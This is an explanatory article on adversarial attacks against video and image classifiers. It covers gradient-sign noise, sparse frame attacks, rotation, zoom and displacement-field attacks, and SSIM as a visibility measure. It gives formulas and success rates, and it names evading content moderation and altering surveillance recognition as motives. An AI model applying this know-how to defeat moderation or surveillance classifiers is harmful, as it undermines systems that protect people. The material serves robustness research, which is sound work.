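# Rotation, scaling and added noise as attacks on video classifiers

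## How video classifiers work and what an attack on one is

A video classifier is a program that names the action or event in a short clip, such as "playing guitar" or "long jump". Most current ones are neural networks, whose internal numbers (weights) developers set by training on thousands of labelled clips. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, only slightly to a human eye, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that runs many attacks against many video classifiers. It gives evading content moderation and altering the recognised action in surveillance footage as motives for making such examples.

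An attacker can change a frame in two basic ways. Additive noise changes each pixel's value by a small amount without moving the pixel. A spatial transformation, such as a slight rotation or zoom, moves pixels. DeepSAVA, an attack from 2021, combines both on selected frames. Noise is simpler and the easiest way to learn the terms and arithmetic of attacks in general.

### From a clip to a label

A colour video is a block of numbers with four dimensions: frames, height, width and colour channels (red, green and blue). Each number is a brightness, usually from 0 to 255. The average clip in UCF101, a dataset compiled from YouTube (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012), lasts 7.21 seconds at 25 frames per second, with frames of 320 by 240 pixels. It therefore contains about 180 frames and 41 million numbers.

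A video classifier first decodes the file and picks a fixed number of frames, often at regular intervals. It then resizes and crops each frame to a square, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, and rescales the pixel values. A neural network turns these frames into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the label. For a whole video, the program usually repeats this process on several clips and averages the results. In *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018) averaged over 30 views of each video, using 3 crops from each of 10 clips.

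An attacker's change to a frame that the program never samples has no effect, and a change to one clip out of ten has to outweigh the other nine. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that reported robustness can reflect protocol choices like these as much as the model's behaviour.

### Types of classifier

The oldest approach applies an image classifier, such as Inception-v3, to each frame separately and averages the predictions. This is convenient, but the average doesn't depend on the order of the frames. Carreira and Zisserman (2017) point out in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* that the model therefore cannot distinguish someone opening a door from someone closing it.

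One remedy is to feed the image network's output into a second network that keeps a memory of earlier frames. The image network is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the picture, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge. In a CNN+LSTM, the CNN turns each frame into a list of features and passes the list to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that updates an internal state frame by frame. Carreira and Zisserman kept one frame in every five and used the output after the last one as the classification.

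3D convolutional networks use filters that span time as well as space. C3D, introduced by Tran, Bourdev and colleagues in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (2014), takes 16 frames as input, and each of its filters covers 3 by 3 pixels over 3 consecutive frames. A 3D filter's output keeps a time dimension, whereas an ordinary 2D filter applied to a stack of frames produces a single flat image, so the temporal information is lost after the first layer. I3D, from Carreira and Zisserman, "inflates" a trained image network by repeating each flat filter N times along the time axis and dividing its weights by N, so that a video of one repeated photograph produces the same response as the photograph itself. Using colour frames alone, I3D reached 71.1% accuracy on the Kinetics dataset, compared with 63.3% for the CNN+LSTM and 56.1% for a variant of C3D, though the C3D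 variant had no prior training on photographs.

SlowFast networks use a slow pathway for appearance and a fast pathway for motion. The slow pathway takes 4 frames from a 64-frame clip, and the fast pathway takes 32. The fast pathway has an eighth as many channels, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the total computation. Connections carry its motion information to the slow pathway.

Video transformers use an operation called attention instead of convolution. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, which cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Eight frames of 224 by 224 pixels give 1,568 patches. Attention updates each patch with a weighted sum of information from other patches, where the weights depend on how well the patches match. To save computation, TimeSformer first compares each patch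 with patches at the same position in other frames, then with patches in its own frame. This takes 206 comparisons per patch, instead of 1,569 for a full comparison. Some later designs combine frames earlier. According to *OnlyAct* (2026), V-JEPA 2 groups every two frames, so each unit of input covers both frames at the first layer.

The older types have not gone away. The 30 models in VCR-Bench include C3D, I3D, SlowFast and TimeSformer next to much newer ones.

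Four public datasets recur in the attack literature:

- UCF101 has 13,320 clips of 101 actions, many of them with camera movement.
- HMDB51 has 51 actions from films, YouTube and other web video, in 6,766 clips by the count of Soomro and colleagues and 6,869 by that of *Spatio-Temporal Similarity Volume Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Action Recognition* (2026).
- Jester, from Materzynska, Berger and colleagues, in *The Jester Dataset*, has 148,092 three-second clips of people making hand gestures at a camera, in 27 classes.
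- Kinetics-400 has YouTube clips of about ten seconds in 400 action classes, with about 240,000 for training and 20,000 for validation.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute how the output responds to every pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit videos and look at the outputs. Black-box attacks therefore use many queries to find out what a white-box attacker can calculate directly. VCR-Bench allows 20 iterations for its iterative white-box attacks and 200 for its black-box ones.

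Attackers also work under a limit on how much they may change, since anyone can defeat a classifier by replacing the video. The usual limit is a norm budget, the largest permitted change in pixel values. Under the maximum norm, a budget of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A norm budget suits noise but fits displacement poorly, because moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change some values by a hundred steps while the picture looks the same. Some attacks therefore use a visual similarity score, such as the structural similarity index (SSIM).

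The success rate is the share of attacked videos that the classifier mislabels, and it depends on which videos are counted. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 videos correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 60 of those 80. Plinskiy and colleagues count only videos that the model classified correctly before the attack, so they would report 75%. Counting every wrong label after the attack would give 80%, if the 20 videos that were already mislabeled stayed wrong.

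An adversarial example transfers when it works against a model other than the one it was made for. An attacker without access to the target model can exploit this by building a substitute, making an adversarial example against it, and submitting that example to the target.

### One gradient-sign step

The standard example of a noise-only attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It uses the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The attacker keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by the full budget ε in that direction:

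$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

If a pixel has a red value of 120 and the budget is 8, a gradient of +0.0003 raises the value to 128. A gradient of −0.02 lowers a neighbouring pixel from 121 to 113. Both values change by 8, even though the second gradient is far larger in magnitude, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. A pixel at 252 with a positive gradient would go to 260, but an 8-bit image cannot store values above 255, so the attacker clips it to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

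Goodfellow and colleagues explain why changes this small can alter the answer, using a model that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the total by ε × m × n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ε of 8/255 and an average weight of 0.001, the shift is about 4.7, although each value contributes only a tiny part of it. Random noise of the same strength shifts the total far less, because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

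Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not simple sums, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. In their best-known demonstration, a step of about the smallest brightness difference that an 8-bit image can record changed a network's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". Later attacks usually take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each.

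### What time adds

A video gives the attacker more values to change. TimeSformer's eight frames hold 1.2 million, eight times as many as one photograph. In the simple additive model, with weights of the same size, the same budget would shift the score eight times as far. The attacker can therefore get the same shift as in a photograph with fainter noise, or by changing only a few of the frames.

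A sparse attack alters only a few frames, so the attacker must choose which ones. The key frame is the one whose alteration most affects the classifier's answer. Altering fewer frames leaves less for a viewer to notice and less for the attacker to compute, but each altered frame must have a larger effect on the classifier's answer.

Video classifiers can also use motion, and how much they depend on it varies widely between datasets. Bertasius and colleagues trained a version of TimeSformer in which patches exchange information only within their own frame. On Kinetics-400 its accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 78.0% for the full model. On Something-Something V2, where the order of events matters more, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 36.6%. *Only Time Can Tell* (2019) tested the importance of time by shuffling the frames and checking whether the action was still recognisable; for many classes one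 frame is enough. Motion matters more in Jester, because most of its gestures, such as zooming in and zooming out with two fingers, come in pairs or families that often cannot be told apart from a single frame.

Individual classes can show the same pattern. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) examined five clips that a classifier had labelled "wash". The explanation method marked fewer than one frame in eight as important for motion, yet the classifier was about 90% confident. It may need only a sink and running water to choose that label. The paper does not treat this as proof of a shortcut. It proposes testing for one directly by freezing the clip on its most informative frame and checking whether the classifier stays confident.

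In datasets where appearance determines the label, an attacker may only need to corrupt the appearance of a few frames. Where motion determines the label, shifting the pixels of one frame relative to its neighbours also adds movement that was never in the scene, which an attack on a photograph can't do.

### A noise attack on a few frames

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, set out to alter as few frames as possible. In the version published at the AAAI conference, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2019) present the method as the first white-box attack on video. It uses additive noise only. If X is the video, E the noise and p the probability that the network gives to the correct label of the altered video, the attack on a single clip looks for the E that minimises

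$$\lambda \lVert E \rVert_{2,1} - \log(1 - p)$$

The first term penalizes the noise, and the constant λ sets the weight of that penalty. The second term penalizes the attack for failing. It is about 4.6 when the network is 99% sure of the correct label, and 0.1 when it is only 10% sure.

The penalty on the noise uses the l2,1 norm. For each frame, it squares all the changes, adds them up and takes the square root, which gives the frame's Euclidean length (the l2 norm). Then it adds the lengths of all the frames. If the noise has length 1 in each of four frames, the l2,1 norm is 4. If the attacker instead puts noise of length 2 into one frame and none into the others, it is 2. The l2 norm over the whole video is 2 in both cases, so a penalty based on it would not favor either. The l2,1 norm therefore gives a smaller penalty to noise concentrated in a few frames, though it doesn't limit how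 many pixels change within a frame.

This pressure alone reduced the noise towards the end of the video. To control exactly how many frames were altered, Wei and colleagues added a mask that sets the noise to zero in all but the first few frames. They tested it on 40-frame videos from UCF101 with a CNN+RNN network (RNN stands for recurrent neural network), a type that includes CNN+LSTM.

| Altered frames (of 40) | Success rate | Mean absolute change per pixel |
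|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

As the last row shows, noise in a single frame changed the label of more than half the videos. The noise was stronger when fewer frames were altered. Wei and colleagues judged even the strongest noise invisible, but they based this on example frames and ran no test with viewers. Altering fewer frames also sped up computation, from 2.9 seconds per iteration for all 40 frames to 0.09 seconds for one.

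They explain this by the recurrent network's memory, which carries the disturbance forward into clean frames. The frame-by-frame predictions support this, because clean frames after the altered ones also received wrong labels, although in one example the last four frames were labelled correctly again. Memory cannot fully explain the result, however, because with noise in the first 20 frames, the attack also succeeded on 87.3% of videos when the network had no memory and averaged over frames. Noise made for an LSTM also transferred to other networks. It worked on 97.1% of videos against a GRU, another recurrent network with a long memory, and on 76.8% against the averaging network.

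All of these targets extract features from one frame at a time, so the results are weak evidence about 3D convolution or transformers. The reported masks also always allowed changes to the opening frames. Wei and colleagues did not test whether a better-chosen frame would have raised the 59.7%. Later sparse attacks, including DeepSAVA, search for such a frame.

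## Rotation, scaling and pixel displacement as ways to fool a classifier

Rotation and scaling apply a single transformation to the whole frame, while a displacement field shifts each pixel by its own small amount. Attackers can use either, but most research on how well they work has tested photographs rather than video.

### The formulas

Positions are easiest to measure from the centre of the frame, with x for the horizontal distance and y for the vertical. A rotation by the angle θ moves the point (x, y) to

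$$\begin{bmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \end{bmatrix}$$

Scaling by a factor s multiplies both distances by s, so s = 1.02 is a 2% zoom:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} s & 0 \\ 0 & s \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \end{bmatrix}$$

Both are special cases of the affine transformation, which has six numbers:

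$$\begin{bmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} a & b & c \\ d & e & f \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The numbers c and f shift the whole frame (translation). The other four produce rotation, scaling, skew and any combination of these. Every affine transformation keeps straight lines straight.

In a 224 by 224 pixel frame, a corner is about 158 pixels from the centre. The table shows how far a slight rotation and a slight zoom move the corner and two other points.

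| Point | Distance from centre (pixels) | Movement under 1° rotation | Movement under 2% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 158.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Middle of a side | 112 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Near the centre | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A rotation moves points around the centre of the frame, and a zoom moves them away from it. In both cases, points farther from the centre move more, so an object in the middle hardly moves.

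A displacement field lists the movement itself, as a horizontal shift u and a vertical shift v for each pixel. *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) gives the conversion from an affine transformation:

$$u = (a-1)x + by + c, \qquad v = dx + (e-1)y + f$$

Rotations and zooms are thus displacement fields in which six numbers determine all the shifts. In a general field, each pixel has its own u and v, so a frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 100,352 free numbers if the red, green and blue values of a pixel move together, as in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020).

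### Bilinear interpolation

A program usually builds the transformed frame backwards. For each pixel of the new frame, it calculates where in the old frame the content should come from and takes the value there, which leaves no holes in the new frame. The calculated position usually falls between pixels, so the program needs a rule for choosing a value.

The simplest way to fill in a rotated frame is to copy the nearest pixel from the original. As the angle changes, each pixel's value stays the same until the position it is copied from crosses the midpoint between two pixels, and then the value jumps. The gradient with respect to the angle is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to decide which way to turn the frame.

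Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the closer ones. If U is the old frame, and m and n number its columns and rows, the value at position (x, y) is

$$V = \sum_{n,m} U_{nm}\,(1-|x-m|)\,(1-|y-n|)$$

where the sum covers only those four pixels. Suppose the position lies 0.3 pixels to the right of a column with brightness 20, and the next column has brightness 230. The result is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 230 = 83. Moving the position another 0.1 pixels to the right gives 104. The value now changes smoothly, at a rate of 210 per pixel, which is the difference between the two columns.

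Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, used this property to pass gradients through a transformation. For a rotation, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial V_i}\left(\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial V_i}{\partial y_i}\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

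The gradient of the loss with respect to the rotation angle is a sum over all pixels, where each pixel contributes the product of three factors. The first is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel's value, which noise attacks also use. The second is the rate at which that value changes as its source position moves. The third is the rate at which the source position moves as the angle changes, which is larger far from the centre. The sign of the sum indicates which way to turn the frame to raise the loss. A displacement field doesn't require a sum over the frame, because each pixel's shift has its own gradient.

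Jaderberg and colleagues built a module, the spatial transformer, that learns to straighten or crop a network's input to make it easier to classify. A CNN with this module misclassified 0.7% of rotated handwritten digits, compared with 1.2% for an ordinary CNN with the same number of parameters. An attacker can use the same calculation to find a transformation that makes the input harder to classify.

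The gradient depends only on the four nearest pixels. If a position lies in a patch of uniform colour three pixels from an edge, its gradient is zero, even though a four-pixel shift across the edge would change the value greatly. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) argues that bilinear sampling is unreliable for this kind of optimisation. An attacker can rely on the gradient for shifts of a fraction of a pixel, but less so for large rotations.

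### How moving pixels differs from adding noise

A shift of one pixel changes almost nothing in a patch of clear sky, but at an edge between brightness 20 and brightness 230 it changes a value by 210. A typical norm budget for noise is 8, which would limit the shift at such an edge to about 0.04 pixels. If the edge is in a corner of the frame and lies across the direction of movement, this limits the rotation to about 0.014 degrees. A norm budget would therefore rule out nearly every rotation of an ordinary photograph.

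Noise can also add a faint pattern to a blank wall, which displacement can't do because moving the wall's pixels leaves it blank. Bilinear interpolation always produces a value between the lowest and highest of the four surrounding pixels, so displacement can't create a brightness outside that range.

Noise and spatial transformations also differ in how much freedom they give the attacker. An attacker adding noise to a 224 × 224 colour frame can choose 150,528 values independently. A rotation has one parameter, and an affine transformation has six. A displacement field has almost as many values as noise, but attackers usually require neighbouring pixels to move together, because independent shifts would scramble the picture. They limit the angle and distance of the movement or penalise unevenness in the field, instead of using a norm budget.

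### Searching for a harmful rotation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested the simplest version of the attack, rotation and translation without added noise. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and translations of up to roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels for CIFAR10 (32-by-32-pixel images, 10 classes) and 24 pixels for ImageNet (299-pixel photographs, 1,000 classes). The classifiers were ResNets, a common type of CNN.

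They compared three ways of finding the worst transformation:

- Grid search tries 31 angles and 5 translations in each direction, or 775 combinations, and succeeds if any of them produces a wrong label.
- Worst-of-10 draws ten transformations at random and keeps the one on which the model performs worst.
- The gradient attack starts from a random transformation and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss, using the spatial transformer to calculate gradients.

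| Accuracy after | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient attack | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Grid search, rotation only | 24.7% | 45.0% |
| Grid search, translation only | 66.2% | 60.4% |

A grid search over rotations and translations reduced accuracy from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. The attack therefore fooled the classifier on about 97% and 59%, respectively, of the images it had first labelled correctly. On both datasets, rotation reduced accuracy more than translation did, and combining them reduced it more than either alone.

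Rotating an image pushes its corners out of the frame, but this loss of information does not fully explain why classifiers fail. Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and tested classifiers trained on such images. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

The size of the rotations matters more here. A 30-degree rotation moves the corner of a 224-pixel frame by about 82 pixels, compared with 2.8 for a 1-degree rotation. After the larger rotation, the object may still be easy to recognise, but anyone who compares the frame with the original will see the difference. The headline figures therefore show that classifiers handle rotated objects badly, but not that a rotation too small to notice would usually fool them.

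### Why grid search beat the gradient

Accuracy under the gradient attack was about the same as under a single random transformation, so the attack's 200 steps barely improved on its random starting point. With noise, by contrast, gradient methods usually find changes close to the worst possible.

Engstrom and colleagues explained the difference by plotting the loss for individual images against angle and translation. The surface had many small peaks. An attack that only moves uphill stops at the nearest peak, where the loss is often too low to change the label. The surfaces for handwritten digits had fewer peaks, but large flat areas gave the attack no direction to follow. The angles that fooled an ImageNet classifier often formed several separate ranges, and the classifier was correct at the angles in between.

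Having only an angle and two translations to adjust makes this worse, because an attacker stuck at a low local maximum has few other directions to try. It also makes grid search feasible, with 775 tests per image. A grid search over noise would be impossible, because even two options for each of 150,528 values would give 2 to the power of 150,528 combinations.

Grid search and worst-of-10 need only the classifier's outputs, so a black-box attacker can use both. Ten random tries reduced CIFAR10 accuracy to 20%. Video complicates the search if each frame can have its own rotation and translation. Eight frames with 775 options each have about 10²³ combinations, so an attacker would have to transform all frames alike, alter only a few, or use another search method.

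### A separate shift for every pixel

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced stAdv, a targeted white-box attack that optimises a whole displacement field. If t is the label that the attacker wants, the attack looks for the field that minimises

$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} g_i - g_t,\; 0\right) + \tau \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(u_p-u_q)^2 + (v_p-v_q)^2}$$

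Here g is the classifier's score for a class before the softmax. The first term is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, with a minimum of zero. If the correct label has the highest score, 9, and the target scores 4, the term is 5. The second term penalises differences between the shift of each pixel p and the shifts of its neighbours q. The constant τ, which Xiao and colleagues set to 0.05 in their main experiments, sets the relative weight of the two terms.

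The attack proceeds as follows:

1. It applies the current field to the image by bilinear interpolation.
2. It runs the classifier and calculates the two terms.
3. It computes the gradient for every pixel's horizontal and vertical shift.
4. It updates the field with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, and repeats.

On CIFAR-10, stAdv produced the chosen wrong label for 99.6% of images on one ResNet and 98.8% on a larger one. Gradients worked for stAdv although they failed for rotations. This fits the explanation by Engstrom and colleagues, because an attacker who can adjust thousands of separate shifts is less likely to get stuck. The shifts are also small, and bilinear gradients are most accurate over short distances.

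Both studies also attacked networks trained on adversarial noise, and found that this training protected them much less against moved pixels than against noise. One such CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 22.8% of images after a gradient-sign noise attack but 49.2% after stAdv. Engstrom and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another from 80.2% to 6.0% with rotations and translations. When they combined noise with rotation, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

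### Is an optimised field a rotation?

Since every rotation is a displacement field, stAdv could in principle produce one. The penalty makes this unlikely. Take an image of 32 by 32 pixels and calculate the second term without τ:

- Moving the whole image sideways by one pixel has a penalty of 0, because all pixels move alike.
- Rotating it by 1 degree has a penalty of about 69, because each pixel moves slightly differently from its neighbours.
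- Moving a single interior pixel by one pixel's width has a penalty of 8.

A small local bend can therefore have a much lower penalty than a barely visible rotation of the whole image. If bending the outline of one object is enough to change the label, nothing in the optimisation favours rotating the rest of the image.

The displacement fields that Xiao and colleagues plotted look like local bending. The largest shifts were near the edges of objects, and along the edge of a handwritten digit they sometimes pointed in different directions. In a photograph of a mountain bike, almost 90% of the displacement fell on the bike, although the picture contained other objects. Changing the target from goldfish to dog or cat changed the direction of the shifts but not their general location. In a rotation, by contrast, each pixel's shift depends only on its position relative to the centre, not on what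 the picture contains.

These are only a few examples, and a stronger test would fit the best affine transformation to each optimised field and measure how much of the movement it left unexplained. Still, both the examples and the penalty support the conclusion that an optimised field is seldom a rotation.

A slightly tilted camera produces something close to a rotation, but it would not bend a bicycle's outline in the exact way that makes one particular network classify it as a goldfish. Success with an optimised displacement field is therefore evidence of what a deliberate attacker with access to the model can do, but weak evidence about the effect of ordinary rotation or zoom. The same applies to DeepSAVA, because its spatial part is a displacement field.

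### Why classifiers are sensitive to small shifts

A classifier is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. CNNs ought to be invariant to shifts because they slide the same filters over the whole image. When the image shifts, the filter responses should shift with it, so averaging them over the image should give the same result.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) traced the failure partly to subsampling. To save computation, most CNNs keep only some of the filter responses at several stages, such as every second one. Suppose a filter responds only when a wheel is exactly at its centre. If the network keeps only the responses at even positions, it detects a wheel at position 10 but misses the same wheel at position 11.

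In InceptionResNetV2, the downsampling steps multiply to a factor of 60. Exact invariance then holds only for shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one in 3,600 possible shifts. I3D, a video network whose filters are copied from an image network, would have the same weakness if it keeps the image network's downsampling steps.

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Blurring removes detail too fine for the remaining samples to represent, which would otherwise cause errors known as aliasing. Azulay and Weiss use a small example to show why this isn't enough in a neural network. The example has a row of seven responses with a single 1 in the middle, and a copy in which the 1 is one place further left.

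| Step | Original | Shifted copy | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Set values below 5 to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0 and 6 |

Blurring keeps the totals equal through the subsampling, but the final threshold makes them differ. Neural networks apply similar nonlinear steps after most layers, and each can bring back the fine detail that the blur removed. A network without subsampling avoids the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10 and found it fully invariant to shifts, but large images would require too much computation.

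Training can also teach a network invariance, because developers normally show it randomly cropped versions of each picture. According to Azulay and Weiss, the network learns to ignore shifts only in images that resemble the training set, where photographers tend to centre the subject and fill the frame with it. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of test images like these, but it changed the label of the least typical images nearly 30% of the time. Azulay and Weiss found similar rates for some networks when they shrank a picture to 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved or enlarged it by one pixel. They did not search for harmful shifts, so these figures are not attack success rates.

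Larger training sets reduced the problem without removing it. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated a slight turn of the camera, where one column of pixels leaves the frame and a new one enters on the other side. When an attacker could choose the worst shift of at most one pixel, the label changed for 6.5% of images with DINOv2, a transformer trained on a very large image collection, and for 13.5% with an ordinary ResNet-50. With a limit of nine pixels, the figures rose to about 16% and 30%.

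### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Transformers divide a frame into fixed patches, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested a small image transformer, XCiT-Nano, with cyclic shifts, in which columns that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. Choosing the worst whole-pixel shift for each image reduced the model's accuracy from 70.4% to 50.9%. A version redesigned to avoid aliasing scored 69.9% under the same attack, so the original design caused most of the loss. Cyclic shifts are easier to guard against than real camera movement, however, because no part of the picture disappears.

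In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tested VGG-16, an older CNN still in wide use, on rotated images from 160 ImageNet classes. They filled the empty corners with copies of the image instead of black. Accuracy fell linearly as the angle rose from 0 to 20 degrees, where it was still above 62%. Judging by their translation results, accuracy on unshifted images was roughly 73%, so the drop was about 10 percentage points. At that rate, a 1-degree rotation would lower accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

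This effect looks mild next to the results of Engstrom and colleagues, mainly because Alabau-Bosque and colleagues gave every image the same rotation, while an attacker picks the worst angle for each image. Engstrom and colleagues tested both random and worst-case rotations of up to 30 degrees on ImageNet. Random rotations reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 67.9%, and worst-case rotations reduced it to 45.0%. Average losses therefore understate what an attacker can achieve by choosing the angle.

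Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also changed the network to average its responses over the whole image. This cut the average loss due to translation from 0.09 to 0.05, but it did not help with rotation or scaling. Averaging discards a feature's position, but rotation changes the feature itself, and convolution filters respond to edges at particular angles. When the researchers scaled images to between 0.1 and 2 times their original size, accuracy was highest at the original size and fell as the images were shrunk or enlarged.

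Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, tested 20 ImageNet classifiers, including CNNs and transformers, on progressively smaller images. He measured each classifier's minimum scale, the smallest at which it kept a set fraction of its normal accuracy. More accurate classifiers tolerated smaller images, with a correlation of −0.89 between accuracy and minimum scale. On the fitted line, the minimum scale is about 0.74 of the original size for a classifier with 70% accuracy and about 0.56 for one with 84%. Once he had accounted for accuracy, the number of parameters explained almost nothing more.

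Better classifiers seem to cope better with scaling, though this is only a correlation across 20 models. A 2% zoom is far from these limits. An attack with such a small zoom would depend on images whose label is already close to changing, and average accuracy on shrunken images is a poor measure of how many such images there are.

After an image is flipped or rotated, a classifier may also give the correct label but rely on different parts of the picture, sometimes irrelevant ones. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* by looking for the small set of image regions that is enough to produce a classifier's answer. They then trained networks to keep using the corresponding regions after a transformation. This raised average accuracy on transformed ImageNet images by 0.55 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, a newer CNN.

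## How to tell whether a viewer would notice

Attackers use a norm budget as a stand-in for a viewer's judgement, because they can't show every candidate video to a person. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, the paper that introduced DeepSAVA, used SSIM instead. Their argument has three premises:

1. A slight rotation or zoom produces a large norm.
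2. Viewers hardly notice such a change.
3. SSIM stays high after such a change, so it agrees with viewers better than a norm does.

The evidence supports the first premise, supports the second only for very small movements, and contradicts much of the third.

### Norms and small movements

In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) altered a photograph of Albert Einstein in several ways. For each version they calculated the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared changes in pixel value. Its square root is proportional to the l2 norm. They also calculated SSIM and a variant called complex-wavelet SSIM (CW-SSIM), both of which equal 1 for identical pictures.

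| Change to the photograph | Mean squared error | SSIM | CW-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform change in brightness | 309 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 309 | 0.576 | 0.814 |
| Blur | 308 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| Rotation (counter-clockwise) | 590 | 0.549 | 0.917 |
| Zooming out | 694 | 0.505 | 0.925 |
| Shift to the right | 871 | 0.404 | 0.933 |

The rotation, zoom and shift have two to three times the mean squared error of the noise, but Wang and Bovik judged that these three changes cause negligible loss of visual quality. This supports the first premise.

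Norms are also a poor guide to how visible noise is. Wang and Bovik added the same constant to every pixel of a picture, then made a second version by randomly adding or subtracting that constant at each pixel. The mean squared error was 400 in both cases, but the second picture looked far worse. SSIM was 0.982 for the first and 0.403 for the second.

### Viewers and small shifts

In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) measured how well people detect a shift. They cropped patches of 256 by 256 pixels from 50 photographs, then moved the cropping window sideways by 0 to 9 pixels to make a second version. Participants saw the two versions side by side and decided whether they were the same. The results cover 30 people and 150 answers for each size of shift.

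| Shift (pixels) | Answers of "different" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 19.3% |
| 2 | 44.0% |
| 3 | 65.3% |
| 5 | 73.3% |
| 9 | 90.0% |

Ghildyal and Liu told participants that some pairs might contain a shift, because people in a pilot study had not understood what kind of difference to look for. Knowing this probably made them more alert than an ordinary viewer.

The study did not include rotations, but its results for shifts allow a rough comparison. In a 224-pixel frame, a half-degree rotation moves the corners by 1.4 pixels and a 1-degree rotation moves them by 2.8. If people detect rotations as well as they detect shifts, most would miss the half-degree rotation, while a large share of those looking for a change would spot the 1-degree rotation near the edges. The second premise is therefore plausible for movements of about a pixel but doubtful for larger ones.

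### How SSIM works

SSIM compares a small patch x of the original frame with the patch y at the same position in the altered frame. It multiplies three factors, for brightness, contrast and structure:

$$\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

- The brightness factor compares the mean pixel values, μ. It is 1 if the means are equal.
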